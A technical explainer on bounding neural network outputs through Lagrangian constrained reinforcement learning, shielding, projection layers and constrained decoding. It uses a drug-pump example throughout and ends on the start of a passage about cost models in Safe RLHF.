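# Hard output constraints and constrained optimization as bounds on neural network behaviour

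## What it means to bound a network's outputs

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers fitted to data, often billions of them, and hardly at all on rules that a programmer wrote. An output constraint is a limit on what the network can output, such as requiring a drug dose to stay below a maximum, a voltage to stay within a band, or a database query to parse. Engineers can impose such a limit without knowing how the network computes its answers. They either change the training objective or add a component that corrects or blocks outputs. The main methods are Lagrangian constrained reinforcement learning, shielding, output projection layers and constrained decoding. Researchers working on each method use the words "safe" and "constraint" freely, but the guarantees they mean by them differ a good deal.

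### Networks, policies and language models

A network is a function f that turns a list of numbers x into another list y by passing it through hidden layers. A network with one hidden layer computes h = ReLU(Wx + b) and then y = Vh + c. It multiplies the input by a table of adjustable numbers W (the weights), adds b, and replaces every negative result with zero (the ReLU step). It then multiplies by V and adds c to get the output. Large networks stack many such layers. The numbers in h are the network's internal representation of the input. Training compares y with what the designer wanted and adjusts the weights to shrink the error. It puts no direct requirement on h, and quite different internals can produce the same y.

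Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describe a loop in which the learner observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, then the environment moves to a new state and the learner receives a reward. The probability of each new state depends on the previous state and the action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and here a network computes it. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) also attaches costs to states and actions, and requires the expected cost to stay under a limit.

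A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), a paper on grammar-constrained text generation, writes the probability of token v as exp(ℓ(v)) divided by the sum of exp(ℓ(w)) over all tokens w. *AdapTrack* (2025) writes the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Because an exponential is never exactly zero, an unconstrained model can in principle produce any string. One can also treat the model as a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action.

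### A dosing problem

Suppose a network controls a drug pump. At each step it receives the current drug level in the patient's blood, x, and returns a nonnegative dose, u. The body clears half of that level by the next step, so the next level is x/2 + u. More of the drug helps the patient more, but the level must never exceed 12.

The feasible set is the set of outputs that the constraint allows for a given input. Here it contains every dose from 0 to 12 − x/2, so the pump may give up to 7 units at a level of 10 and up to 10 units at a level of 4. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) distinguishes input-dependent constraints like this one from input-independent ones, such as the mechanical limit of an actuator. A pump that cannot deliver more than 9 units would add an input-independent constraint.

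If a patient starts at or below 12, half of the level is at most 6, so the feasible set includes every dose up to 6. Any feasible dose leaves the level at or below 12 again, so the pump will also have feasible doses at the next step. If a patient arrives with a level of 30, half of that is 15, and even a dose of zero breaks the limit. The feasible set for that input is empty, so no method can keep the level within the limit.

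This is a toy problem, but medicine has real problems with the same structure. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists a treatment planner trained under hard dose-volume limits for the organs at risk, along with power grids that have voltage limits and robots that have torque limits.

### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is a condition that every output must meet, and the mechanism that produces the output enforces it. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) expresses this as a requirement that, for each input x, the output f(x) lie in C(x), the feasible set for x. A soft constraint is a condition that training encourages through a penalty but that individual outputs can still violate. In a mobile robot example from *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a soft constraint limits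 the number of crashes per trajectory, while a hard constraint requires that the robot never crash into a pedestrian.

The simplest soft constraint is a fixed penalty. Suppose each unit of drug adds 1 point to the policy's score, and each unit by which the drug level exceeds 12 subtracts c points. With c = 0.8, the best policy overdoses the patient because each unit above 12 still adds 0.2 points overall. With c = 2, the best policy stops exactly at 12. But a trained network only approximates the best policy, and a dose of 7.1 where the best one is 7 takes a patient from 10 to 12.1. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) describes the general problem. Classical theorems show that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, but the approximation may break a limit that the function itself respects, especially where the function is close to that limit. A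 good dosing rule will keep the level close to the limit much of the time, so even small errors can push it over.

A fixed penalty can also fail to give the constrained optimum at any coefficient, as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) show in *Position* with a simple problem. The task is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. The penalized version drops the condition and minimizes cos x + c·sin x. For every c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which violates the condition. For every c above 1, it is at 0, which satisfies the condition but makes cos x larger than necessary. No value of c gives arcsin ε. The coefficient sets how much violation is accepted in exchange for performance, so a designer who wants a limit of 12 cannot specify that limit directly.

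Ramirez and colleagues' preferred example of a remedy keeps the stated limit fixed and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on breaking the constraint. The weight rises while the constraint is violated and falls while it is met with room to spare. They contrast such methods with soft penalties, whereas *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm* classifies them as soft constraints. Both descriptions are fair. The methods aim at a definite limit, but in reinforcement learning that limit usually applies to an average over many steps and many runs, so any single dose can still be too large.

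Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, define a level between hard and soft constraints, at which the condition holds with at least a stated probability p. Hard constraints are the case p = 1. They class limits on expected total cost as soft constraints, along with penalties.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that soft methods need no explicit model of the environment, because the learner picks up safety from experience. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard safety where a single violation would be catastrophic, but warns that it requires accurate models and some tolerance for overcautious behaviour. Soft constraints suit preferences, recoverable violations and exploration in a simulator.

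### Four ways to keep the level under 12

Lagrangian constrained reinforcement learning would penalize the policy for time spent above 12, and would adjust the penalty during training until the expected time above 12 met a stated limit. A shield, a component outside the policy, would use the half-plus-dose rule to work out which doses are safe and would block or replace any other dose before it reached the patient. A projection layer, the last layer of the network, would move the raw output to the nearest number between 0 and 12 − x/2. If a language model wrote the dose as text, constrained decoding would give probability zero to every token that could not lead to a permitted number. At a level of 10, with doses written as single digits, the model could not produce an 8 or a 9.

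A mask is the list of tokens or actions allowed at a given step. A guarantee by construction is a limit that follows from how the output is computed, regardless of what the network has learned.

### Questions to put to a guarantee

The meaning of a guaranteed limit depends on which quantity the method bounds, over which inputs and under which assumptions, whether the bound holds every time or only on average, and whether it is enforced in training or at run time.

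Take averages first, since most confusion starts there. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect seven ways in which researchers write down a safety constraint. Five of them, carried over to the drug pump and with discounting left out, look like this:

| Quantity | Limit | What the limit still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of steps above 12 in a course of treatment | 0.1 | One patient in a hundred spends ten steps above 12 |
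| Probability of ever going above 12 | 0.1 | One patient in ten spends the whole course above 12 |
| Average level at each step | 12 | Half of the patients stand at 8 and half at 14 |
| Number of steps above 12 in each course, with probability 1 | 3 | Every patient goes above 12 three times |
| Level at each step, with probability 1 | 12 | No patient goes above 12 |

Only the last row captures "must never exceed 12", but the others are still useful. The probability of at least one violation is at most the expected number of violations, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to relate the formulations. A policy that satisfies the first row therefore also satisfies the second if the limits are the same. The reverse is not true. If one patient in ten spends ten steps above 12 and the rest spend none, the probability of a violation is 0.1 but the expected number is 1. If the limit in the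 first row is exactly zero, that row is equivalent to the last, because counts that are never negative can average zero only when violations have probability zero.

The bounded quantity may also capture only part of what people care about. A pump that gives 6 units at every step, whatever the level, needs no network and keeps every patient who starts at or below 12 within the limit forever, but it may treat nobody well. Constrained decoding of text has the same limitation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) state in *Decode-Time Grammars* that their guarantees cover what the decoder can emit, not which outputs the model makes more likely. A grammar mask ensures that a finished program parses, but not that the program is ever finished or does the right thing.

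A penalty acts only on the data used in training, and Ramirez and colleagues concede that a constraint satisfied on that data need not hold on new data. The concern is greatest for off-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind that the training data contained very rarely or not at all. Min and Azizan add that networks with soft constraints often break the limit slightly even on familiar inputs. Methods that enforce constraints by construction can make stronger claims. For instance, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, claim provable adherence for all inputs. However, a projection works only when a permitted output exists, so Min and Azizan assume that every input has one. In the dosing problem, that assumption fails for levels above 24.

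The other assumptions concern the world. Brunke and colleagues note that safety guarantees for robots can come only from the assumptions and structure built into the problem setup. The pump controls the dose, but the limit is on the drug level, which the equation x/2 + u predicts for the next step. If a patient's kidneys are weak and 70 percent of the drug remains after each step, the "safe" dose of 7 at a level of 10 gives 14. If the sensor reads 8 when the true level is 10, the calculated maximum dose is 8 and the patient ends at 13. Brunke and colleagues reasonably leave state estimation out of their review, but a hospital could not ignore it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, stress that sensors in robots and other physical systems are noisy, late and partial, and that a system has to keep its estimates separate from confirmed outcomes. A designer can add protection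 by planning for the worst case. If the body may retain anything up to 70 percent, a cap of 12 − 0.7x is safe throughout that range, but it gives most patients less than they could take.

Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes safety during training from safety at deployment. A pump that learns in a simulator can overdose simulated patients without harming anyone, but one that learns on a ward needs the limit from its first dose. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, note that methods which penalize violations during training do not guarantee that the network will obey the constraint once it is in use. According to Zhao and colleagues, training without the constraint and adding it at the end keeps the limit but can reduce performance, because the network never learned to work with the correction. Their own layer, like that of Goertzen and colleagues, is active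 during both training and deployment.

### The appeal where networks are opaque

Nobody can reliably establish what a large model will do by reading its weights, which would be the alternative to bounding its outputs from outside. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output, partly because models spread information over many neurons. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that the learning process is about as hard to understand as the function it produces.

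Formal verification tries to prove that a finished network meets a condition for every input in some range. It does not require anyone to understand the weights, but it does require analysing the whole network. According to Min and Azizan, exact verifiers have not scaled to practical networks, and approximate verifiers, which never certify a network wrongly, often fail to certify networks that meet the condition.

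The cap on the dose consists of one halving, one subtraction and one comparison. A pharmacist can check it in a minute, and the check stays valid if the manufacturer retrains the network or replaces it with one a thousand times larger. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same claim for shields, whose correctness depends on the form of the learner's inputs and outputs, not its inner workings. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to such a replacement. In language models ranging from 0.6 billion to 236 billion parameters, they masked references to names missing from the program or database at hand, and they report that these references disappeared at every size.

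Of the four methods, only Lagrangian training produces a policy with no separate part that enforces the limit and that an inspector could examine. The multiplier affects training, but the trained policy is an ordinary network. Evidence that it respects its limit has to come from mathematical analysis of the training procedure or from tests of the trained policy.

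## Lagrangian constrained reinforcement learning: limits on expected cost

The theorems about Lagrangian training concern the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). They establish more about the best achievable reward than about the network that engineers deploy.

### The problem and its Lagrangian

A CMDP consists of states s, actions a, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward r(s, a), a cost c(s, a) and a budget b. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, write the task for a policy π in this form:

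maximize R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ b

The expectation E averages over starting states, the policy's random choices and the environment's random responses. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later steps count less. For the drug pump, c could be 1 for every hour in which the patient's level exceeds 12. With γ = 0.99 per hour, an hour above the limit on the tenth day counts only about a tenth as much as one at the start. A designer who considers both equally bad should drop the discounting or set γ much closer to 1.

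The Lagrangian combines reward and cost in one expression, with a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − b)

Solving the constrained problem is the same as choosing the policy that does best against an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to minimize L. If the policy exceeds the budget, the opponent can lower L without limit by raising λ. If the policy stays within the budget, the lowest L the opponent can reach is R(π), by making the second term zero.

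Lagrangian methods reverse the order. They fix λ, find the policy with the highest L, and then look for the λ at which this highest value is smallest. The reversal helps because, for a fixed λ, L is the expected total of r − λc plus the constant λb, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximize without being modified to handle the constraint. The multiplier λ sets how many points of reward are subtracted per unit of cost.

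The reversed problem (the dual) never has a lower value than the original. For any λ, the policy that maximizes L scores at least as high on L as the best policy within the budget, whose L is at least its reward. The difference between the two problems' values is the duality gap. If this gap is positive, no value of λ reproduces the limit exactly.

### The training loop

Each round of a primal-dual algorithm has three steps:

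1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy on the adjusted reward r − λc.
2. Run the policy and estimate its cost C.
3. Replace λ by max(0, λ + α(C − b)), where α is a step size.

A pump that makes one decision per patient is enough to show the loop at work. Suppose it chooses between two regimens. The cautious regimen is worth 6.1 points and never takes the level above 12. The aggressive regimen is worth 10 points and keeps the patient above 12 for half an hour on average. The budget is 0.1 hours per patient. The aggressive regimen has an adjusted reward of 10 − 0.5λ, so it wins as long as λ is below 7.8. With α = 5 and a start at λ = 0, the first ten rounds go like this:

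| Round | λ | Regimen chosen | Expected hours above 12 | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | aggressive | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | aggressive | 0.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | aggressive | 0.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | aggressive | 0.5 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | cautious | 0 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 7.5 | aggressive | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 7 | 9.5 | cautious | 0 | 9 |
| 8 | 9 | cautious | 0 | 8.5 |
| 9 | 8.5 | cautious | 0 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | cautious | 0 | 7.5 |

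From round 6 on, the pattern repeats every five rounds, with one aggressive round and four cautious ones. The multiplier oscillates around its optimal value, and the policy's expected cost keeps alternating between above and below the budget.

In practice, step 1 is usually a few gradient steps rather than a full maximization, and step 2 estimates the expected cost from samples. Girstl and colleagues update the multiplier at the end of each episode, using only that episode's cost. Rare but severe costs make such estimates unreliable. Suppose a policy puts one patient in fifty above the limit for ten hours and never puts the others above it. Its expected cost is 0.2 hours, twice the budget. But about 36 percent of batches of fifty patients contain no such case, and the multiplier falls after each of those batches.

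### Why a price can stand in for a limit

In the pump problem, the best policy within the budget gives the aggressive regimen to one patient in five, at random. Its expected cost is exactly 0.1 hours and its expected reward is 6.88. At λ = 7.8 the Lagrangian is also 6.88 for both regimens (10 − 7.8 × 0.4 for the aggressive one and 6.1 + 7.8 × 0.1 for the other), so the duality gap is zero here.

It is less obvious that this holds for CMDPs in general, because duality gaps normally vanish in convex problems and a CMDP is not convex in the policy. Suppose a policy chooses left or right at a place A. Going right leads to a place B, where a second move to the right earns one point. Always going right earns 1, and always going left earns 0. Averaging the action probabilities of these two policies gives a policy that goes right with probability one half at each place. It earns a quarter of a point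 on average, which is less than one half, the average of the two policies' earnings.

The way around this is to describe a policy by its occupancies. The occupancy μ(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The reward is then the sum of μ(s, a)r(s, a) over all pairs, and the cost is the sum of μ(s, a)c(s, a). Both are linear in μ. A set of nonnegative numbers μ comes from some policy exactly when it balances at every state s′, with ρ(s′) the probability of starting there:

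Σₐ′ μ(s′, a′) = ρ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a)

The left side counts departures from s′ and the right side counts arrivals. Maximizing a linear reward under these linear conditions and a linear cost limit is a linear program. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, credit this formulation to Altman's textbook on CMDPs. The solution gives the policy π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σₐ′ μ(s, a′). In the example with A and B, averaging the occupancies gives a policy that goes right half of the time at A and always at B, which recovers the half point lost by averaging the action probabilities.

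With few states and known transition probabilities, one can solve the linear program directly, without multipliers. Reinforcement learning is used when there are too many states or the probabilities are unknown. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove that the duality gap is also zero in these cases, even with continuous states and actions. Their proof takes the best policies for two different budgets and averages their occupancies. The policy with the averaged occupancies costs no more than the average of the two budgets and earns the average of the two rewards. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, which implies a zero gap by a standard theorem.

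The proof requires bounded rewards and costs, and Slater's condition, which is that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget. It also requires a rich class of policies, and Paternain and colleagues allow any probability distribution over actions in each state. This randomness is part of what makes the theorem true, although one might want to remove it from a medical device. If the pump could use only one regimen for everybody, the best policy within the budget would be the cautious one, worth 6.1. The dual value would still be 6.88, so the restriction alone would create a gap of 0.78.

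A neural network of fixed size cannot represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues handle this by assuming that, in every state, the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total difference of ε. The occupancies, scaled to add up to 1, then differ by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total, and a good enough network can make the loss in reward arbitrarily small. But when γ is close to 1, ε must be very small for the bound to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1, half the largest possible difference between two distributions. The result also concerns only which networks exist. Gradient training may not find them, and Paternain and colleagues call the inner maximization intractable for general policies.

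### The guarantee covers a mixture

When the duality gap is zero, the optimal multiplier gives the correct value for the constrained problem, but a policy that is optimal at that multiplier may still exceed the cost limit. In the pump example, both regimens and every random mix of them are optimal at λ = 7.8, and most of these mixes have an expected cost above or below the limit.

What the loop does deliver is a guarantee about averages, and the derivation is short. Step 3 makes λ rise by at least α(C − b) in each round, because cutting λ off at zero can only raise it. Add up these changes over T rounds, starting from λ₁, and divide by αT:

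average cost − b ≤ (λ_{T+1} − λ₁) / (αT)

If the multiplier stays bounded, the average violation shrinks to zero as training goes on. In the example, the average cost is 0.25 hours over the first ten rounds, 0.115 over the first hundred and 0.1015 over the first thousand. The cost of the policy in round T enters the argument only as one of the T terms in the average.

The guarantee therefore covers a mixture of policies. To deploy the mixture, an engineer stores the policy from every round and draws one at random at the start of each run. Lu and colleagues object that this takes a great deal of memory and that the drawn policy may violate the constraint badly. They observe that practitioners instead deploy the last policy and give up the guarantee. In the pump example, stopping after round 10 gives a policy that never uses its budget, while stopping one round later gives one that exceeds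 it fivefold.

Averaging occupancies, as with A and B above, would convert the mixture into a single policy. For the pump, this gives the random one-in-five rule. With a thousand stored networks and a continuous state space, though, averaging would require estimating how often each network visits each state, so storing the networks may be easier.

The oscillation comes from the problem itself, not from a crude step size. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that monitors two regions, R₁ and R₂, and must spend at least a third of its time in each. It should spend the rest in a third region, R₀. From R₀ it can move to either of the other two, and from each of those it can stay or return to R₀. The best policy chooses between its two options with equal probability everywhere, which gives each region a third of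 the time. Suppose the robot earns a fixed reward for time in each region. Unless R₁ and R₂ both earn as much as R₀, the policy with the highest total reward spends too little time in at least one of them. If all three earn the same, every policy gets the same total, including the policy that stays in R₁ forever. No choice of rewards for R₁ and R₂ therefore singles out the policy that solves the problem, even though the duality gap is zero.

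Girstl and colleagues write that the Lagrangian approach is guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy with infinite data because the duality gap is zero. The monitoring robot is a counterexample to that inference. The multiplier and the average over rounds can converge while the policies never do.

Current work still often provides guarantees on averages. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that receive only incomplete observations of the state, as a pump with a poor sensor would. The algorithm treats the last few observations and actions as if they were the state, and the theorem bounds the average reward gap and the average violation. The shortened memory introduces an error of up to 2(1 − κ)ˡ/(1 − γ)², where l is the length of the window and κ measures how fast old observations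 stop mattering. If the budget is lowered by this amount, a policy that stays within the lowered budget also respects the true one. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the error falls below one unit of cost, out of a possible hundred, only when the window covers at least 15 steps. The number of possible windows grows exponentially with their length.

### Making the last policy converge

Lu and colleagues obtain a guarantee for the final policy by adding a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian, a technique that optimization researchers have used since the 1960s under the name of the augmented Lagrangian. With signs arranged for a cost budget, their objective is

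R(π) − (β/2)[max(0, C(π) − b + λ/β)² − λ²/β²]

where β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. As β goes to zero, this becomes the ordinary Lagrangian. The penalty matters because the price of cost now rises with the cost itself. Under the ordinary Lagrangian, the adjusted reward of the pump is linear in the share of patients on the aggressive regimen, so the best share is either none or all. With the quadratic term, a share in between can be the unique best.

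In the pump example with β = 20 and λ starting again at 0, the best share of aggressive treatment is 98 percent, at a cost of 0.49 hours. The multiplier then rises by β/2 times the excess over the budget, to 3.9, and the best share falls to 59 percent. Over the next three rounds, λ rises to 5.85, 6.83 and 7.31, and the share falls to about 40, 30 and 25 percent. Each round halves the share's distance from the correct 20 percent, without any jumps. After ten rounds, the policy exceeds the budget by less than a thousandth of an hour.

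The best share in the pump problem can be worked out by hand. In general, each round is a hard problem, because the penalty per unit of cost depends on the expected cost of the policy being trained, so the reward changes as the policy changes. The Bellman equation, the basic tool of reinforcement learning, requires a fixed reward, so it does not apply directly. Lu and colleagues therefore analyse the number of rounds separately from the problem within each round. If a solver's error in round t shrinks as 1/t², then on the order of 1/ε² rounds suffice for a final policy that is within ε of the best reward and exceeds the budget by at most ε.

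Supplying the solver raises the total. For tabular policies, which store a separate probability for each action in each state, Lu and colleagues prove that on the order of 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations are enough, so halving the permitted error ε multiplies the work by 64. They assume that training can start in every state with some minimum probability, and they name the bound's strong dependence on this minimum as a main limitation. They obtain the same rate for log-linear policies, which compute a weighted sum of fixed features for each action and apply a softmax, if the features can express the required policies almost exactly.

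Others have proved faster rates for tabular problems. Lu and colleagues note that one earlier algorithm needs only on the order of log(1/ε) gradient evaluations, far fewer than theirs, but that its analysis does not extend beyond the tabular case. They test their own method on neural networks but prove no theorem for them. On continuous control tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, it performs about as well as established methods, including a heavily engineered version of an ordinary Lagrangian algorithm. The theory therefore covers the last policy in small problems and in problems with good fixed features, but does not yet cover the networks used in practice.

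An older line of work limits the damage that a single update can do. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, extends a method that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. The reasoning uses an inequality on how much two policies can differ in performance, which Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) restate for rewards in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Put cost in the place of reward, and it says that the cost of the new policy is at most an estimate from the old policy's data plus a correction. If the update keeps the estimate within the budget, the correction bounds the violation. Suppose the update also keeps the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a measure of how far their action probabilities differ, below δ. The correction is then at most

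√(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest expected change in cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action and the old policy the rest.

Unlike the mixture guarantee, the bound applies to every policy produced during training, but it is very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows a violation of 140, even though the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100 when each step costs at most 1. The bound is historically important mainly for the idea of taking small, checked steps, not for its numerical value.

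### What an expected limit permits

Suppose training succeeds and the final policy meets the constraint that expected time above 12 is at most 0.1 hours per patient. A policy that takes every patient above 12 for six minutes complies, and so does one that keeps one patient in a hundred there for ten hours. The Lagrangian gives both the same penalty because it multiplies total hours by a constant, regardless of how they are spread across patients.

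Training may even favour the second policy, because a reward-maximizing policy will use its allowed hours above the limit where they add the most reward. If aggressive dosing earns especially high reward in a group that makes up one patient in a hundred, then all of the violations will predictably fall on those patients. Whether the policy meets the limit on expected cost also depends on how common the group is. In a hospital where it makes up five percent of patients, the same policy has an expected cost of 0.5 hours.

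None of this counts against limits on expected cost where only the total matters. Lu and colleagues give the example of a wireless network with an energy budget, and nobody minds which minute uses the energy. A designer can also shape the cost to penalize long excursions more, for instance by charging the square of their length. The ten-hour excursion would then count a hundred times as much as a one-hour excursion. That still limits an average, though of a quantity closer to what the designer minds. (Where nobody can write the cost down, as with harmful text, training has to use a learned cost model, whose errors enter the limit.)

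### Stricter forms and their price

A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation, whether it lasts six minutes or ten hours. The CMDP can express one if the state includes a marker that records whether the patient has ever been above 12, with a cost of 1 at the moment the marker changes. In a course of fixed length without discounting, the expected cost is then the probability of ever exceeding the limit, and the loop can run as before.

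Enforcing a limit on rare harms takes a lot of data. If the designer will tolerate one affected patient in a thousand, a training batch of a hundred patients will usually contain no affected patients. Even after training, it takes about 3,000 patients with none affected to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most one in a thousand.

A budget of zero rules out violations with probability one, but no policy can then have an expected cost strictly below the budget. Slater's condition therefore fails and the general theorems no longer apply, although linear programming duality still holds for finite problems. A zero budget also means that the multiplier can only rise during training. Every violation, including those from exploration or a bad early policy, raises it permanently, and after enough violations the reward hardly affects the policy.

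Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use another method to guarantee, with probability one, that the average over an unlimited run meets each requirement. They give the policy the multiplier as an extra input and train it over a range of multiplier values, so that it learns how to act at each one. They then keep updating the multiplier while the policy is in use. The expected reward stays within αB²/2 of the best possible, where α is again the step size and B bounds how far any single step can be from the required average. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies the requirements with a margin, that observed averages are unbiased, and that the trained policy is optimal for every multiplier value.

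This solution is attractive for the monitoring robot. When the robot has neglected R₂ for a while, the penalty for neglecting it rises, and the robot goes there. For the pump, it would mean running the procedure in the first table on hospital patients. The multiplier starts at zero in the published algorithm, so the first four patients would all receive the aggressive regimen, as would one in five patients after that. The average over all patients would approach 0.1 hours with certainty, but this would not protect the patients given the aggressive regimen. The device would also have to measure the cost in operation, and the deployed system would never settle into a fixed policy that could be tested once and approved.

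### A run-time override against a multiplier

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compares a multiplier with a component that replaces unsafe actions while the system runs. The controllers balance simulated machines: a rod that has to stay upright (Pendulum), a pole on a moving cart (CartPole) and a hovering drone that moves in a vertical plane (Quadrotor). At each decision, the controller chooses an action and how long to hold it, from 0.04 or 0.05 seconds up to 0.32 or 0.4. The controller is rewarded for longer intervals because they require fewer measurements and messages, but they also leave more time for the machine to tip over.

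Both methods use a simplified model to predict the tilt at the end of the chosen interval, then compare the prediction with a threshold of 8.6 degrees for Pendulum, 12 for CartPole and 9.6 for Quadrotor. If the prediction exceeds the threshold, the override discards the chosen action and applies a precomputed conventional controller for the shortest interval. The Lagrangian version still applies the chosen action but subtracts the multiplier λ from the reward. It updates λ in the usual way, with the budget and step size both set to 0.01.

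In both cases the learner was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the long-run value of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Haroon and colleagues trained each version for a million steps, three times with different random seeds, and evaluated each policy on 100 episodes. They report results for the final policy and for the best checkpoint, which is the saved policy with the highest reward per step. In the table, ± gives the standard deviation across the three seeds.

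| Task and checkpoint | Multiplier: steps with actual tilt beyond threshold | Multiplier: mean interval | Override: steps on which it acted | Override: mean interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, best | 7.95 ± 3.81% | 0.304 s | 0.37 ± 0.24% | 0.385 s |
| Pendulum, final | 43.49 ± 48.55% | 0.193 s | 0.51 ± 0.84% | 0.343 s |
| CartPole, best | 0.00 ± 0.00% | 0.149 s | 0.04 ± 0.06% | 0.308 s |
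| CartPole, final | 0.26 ± 0.20% | 0.121 s | 11.61 ± 16.97% | 0.150 s |
| Quadrotor, best | 35.40 ± 5.86% | 0.188 s | 1.96 ± 1.23% | 0.281 s |
| Quadrotor, final | 59.35 ± 12.54% | 0.132 s | 12.23 ± 14.25% | 0.151 s |

Haroon and colleagues report no steps beyond the threshold on any task with the override. The override also allowed longer intervals throughout. They explain that it frees the learner to commit to long intervals without hedging against a penalty.

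The spread on Pendulum deserves more attention than the average. Three percentages can have a mean of 43.49 and a standard deviation of 48.55 only if one is above 95 and another is below 16. So with the same code and settings, one training run produced a policy that spent nearly all of its time beyond the threshold, and another produced a tolerable one. A team that trained once could have ended up with either. Choosing the best checkpoint helps a great deal, but that choice relies on testing and doesn't use the theory.

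The CartPole figures are low partly because an episode ends when the pole passes 12 degrees, which is also the threshold, so an episode can contribute hardly any time beyond it. Haroon and colleagues note that many episodes of the final Lagrangian policies ended early, a failure that the cost signal did not measure. The policies trained with the override also deteriorated. By the end of training, the override was intervening on about 12 percent of steps for CartPole and Quadrotor, with large differences between seeds, evidently compensating for the worse policies.

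This result is limited evidence against Lagrangian methods in general. On Pendulum and Quadrotor, even the best checkpoints failed the test on about 6 and 35 percent of steps respectively, far above the one percent that a budget of 0.01 suggests. These policies did not meet their limit even on average, so the result is evidence of failed optimization more than of how a policy can behave while meeting a limit on expected cost. A DQN picks a single action in each state during evaluation, so the zero-gap theorem for random policies does not cover it directly. The paper describes only one setting for the step size and budget, and better tuning might have helped.

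The multiplier did well in the same paper's test on a three-dimensional quadrotor with twelve state variables. Haroon and colleagues trained the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards a policy for keeping its choices random. The Lagrangian version had no violations, and its mean interval was 0.31 seconds, slightly longer than the 0.30 seconds with the override. They attribute this result to the randomness, which keeps the policy away from the threshold. These runs used one seed, so they cannot show how often training would fail.

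Haroon and colleagues' proof is narrower than their claim that the override has no violations by construction. It shows that, in a linear model of the machine, the conventional controller never increases a certain measure of distance from balance, provided that it stays within the motors' limits. They point out that the tilt can still grow for a while as this measure falls, and that the result does not automatically carry over to the real, nonlinear dynamics. On the three-dimensional quadrotor, the proof fails even for the linear model at the shortest interval they chose.

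## Cost limits in the training of language models

Developers have no formula for measuring how harmful a text is, so they train a second network to score the harm and then limit that score. Safe RLHF introduced this approach in 2023, and most later methods change only one or two parts of it.

### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a language model to people's preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices by scoring each response. Under the usual Bradley–Terry assumption, people prefer a response with score r₁ to one with score r₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)). Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to increase its average score minus β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, usually the model before this training.

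A single preference ranking mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, which can conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user asking how to become a serial killer, where a response can hardly be both helpful and harmless. Crowdworkers therefore ranked responses separately on each quality. They also labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech or financial crime. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model C, which was meant to score harmful responses above zero and safe ones below. The labels are needed to set the zero point, because adding 5 to every cost would not change any comparison the model predicts.

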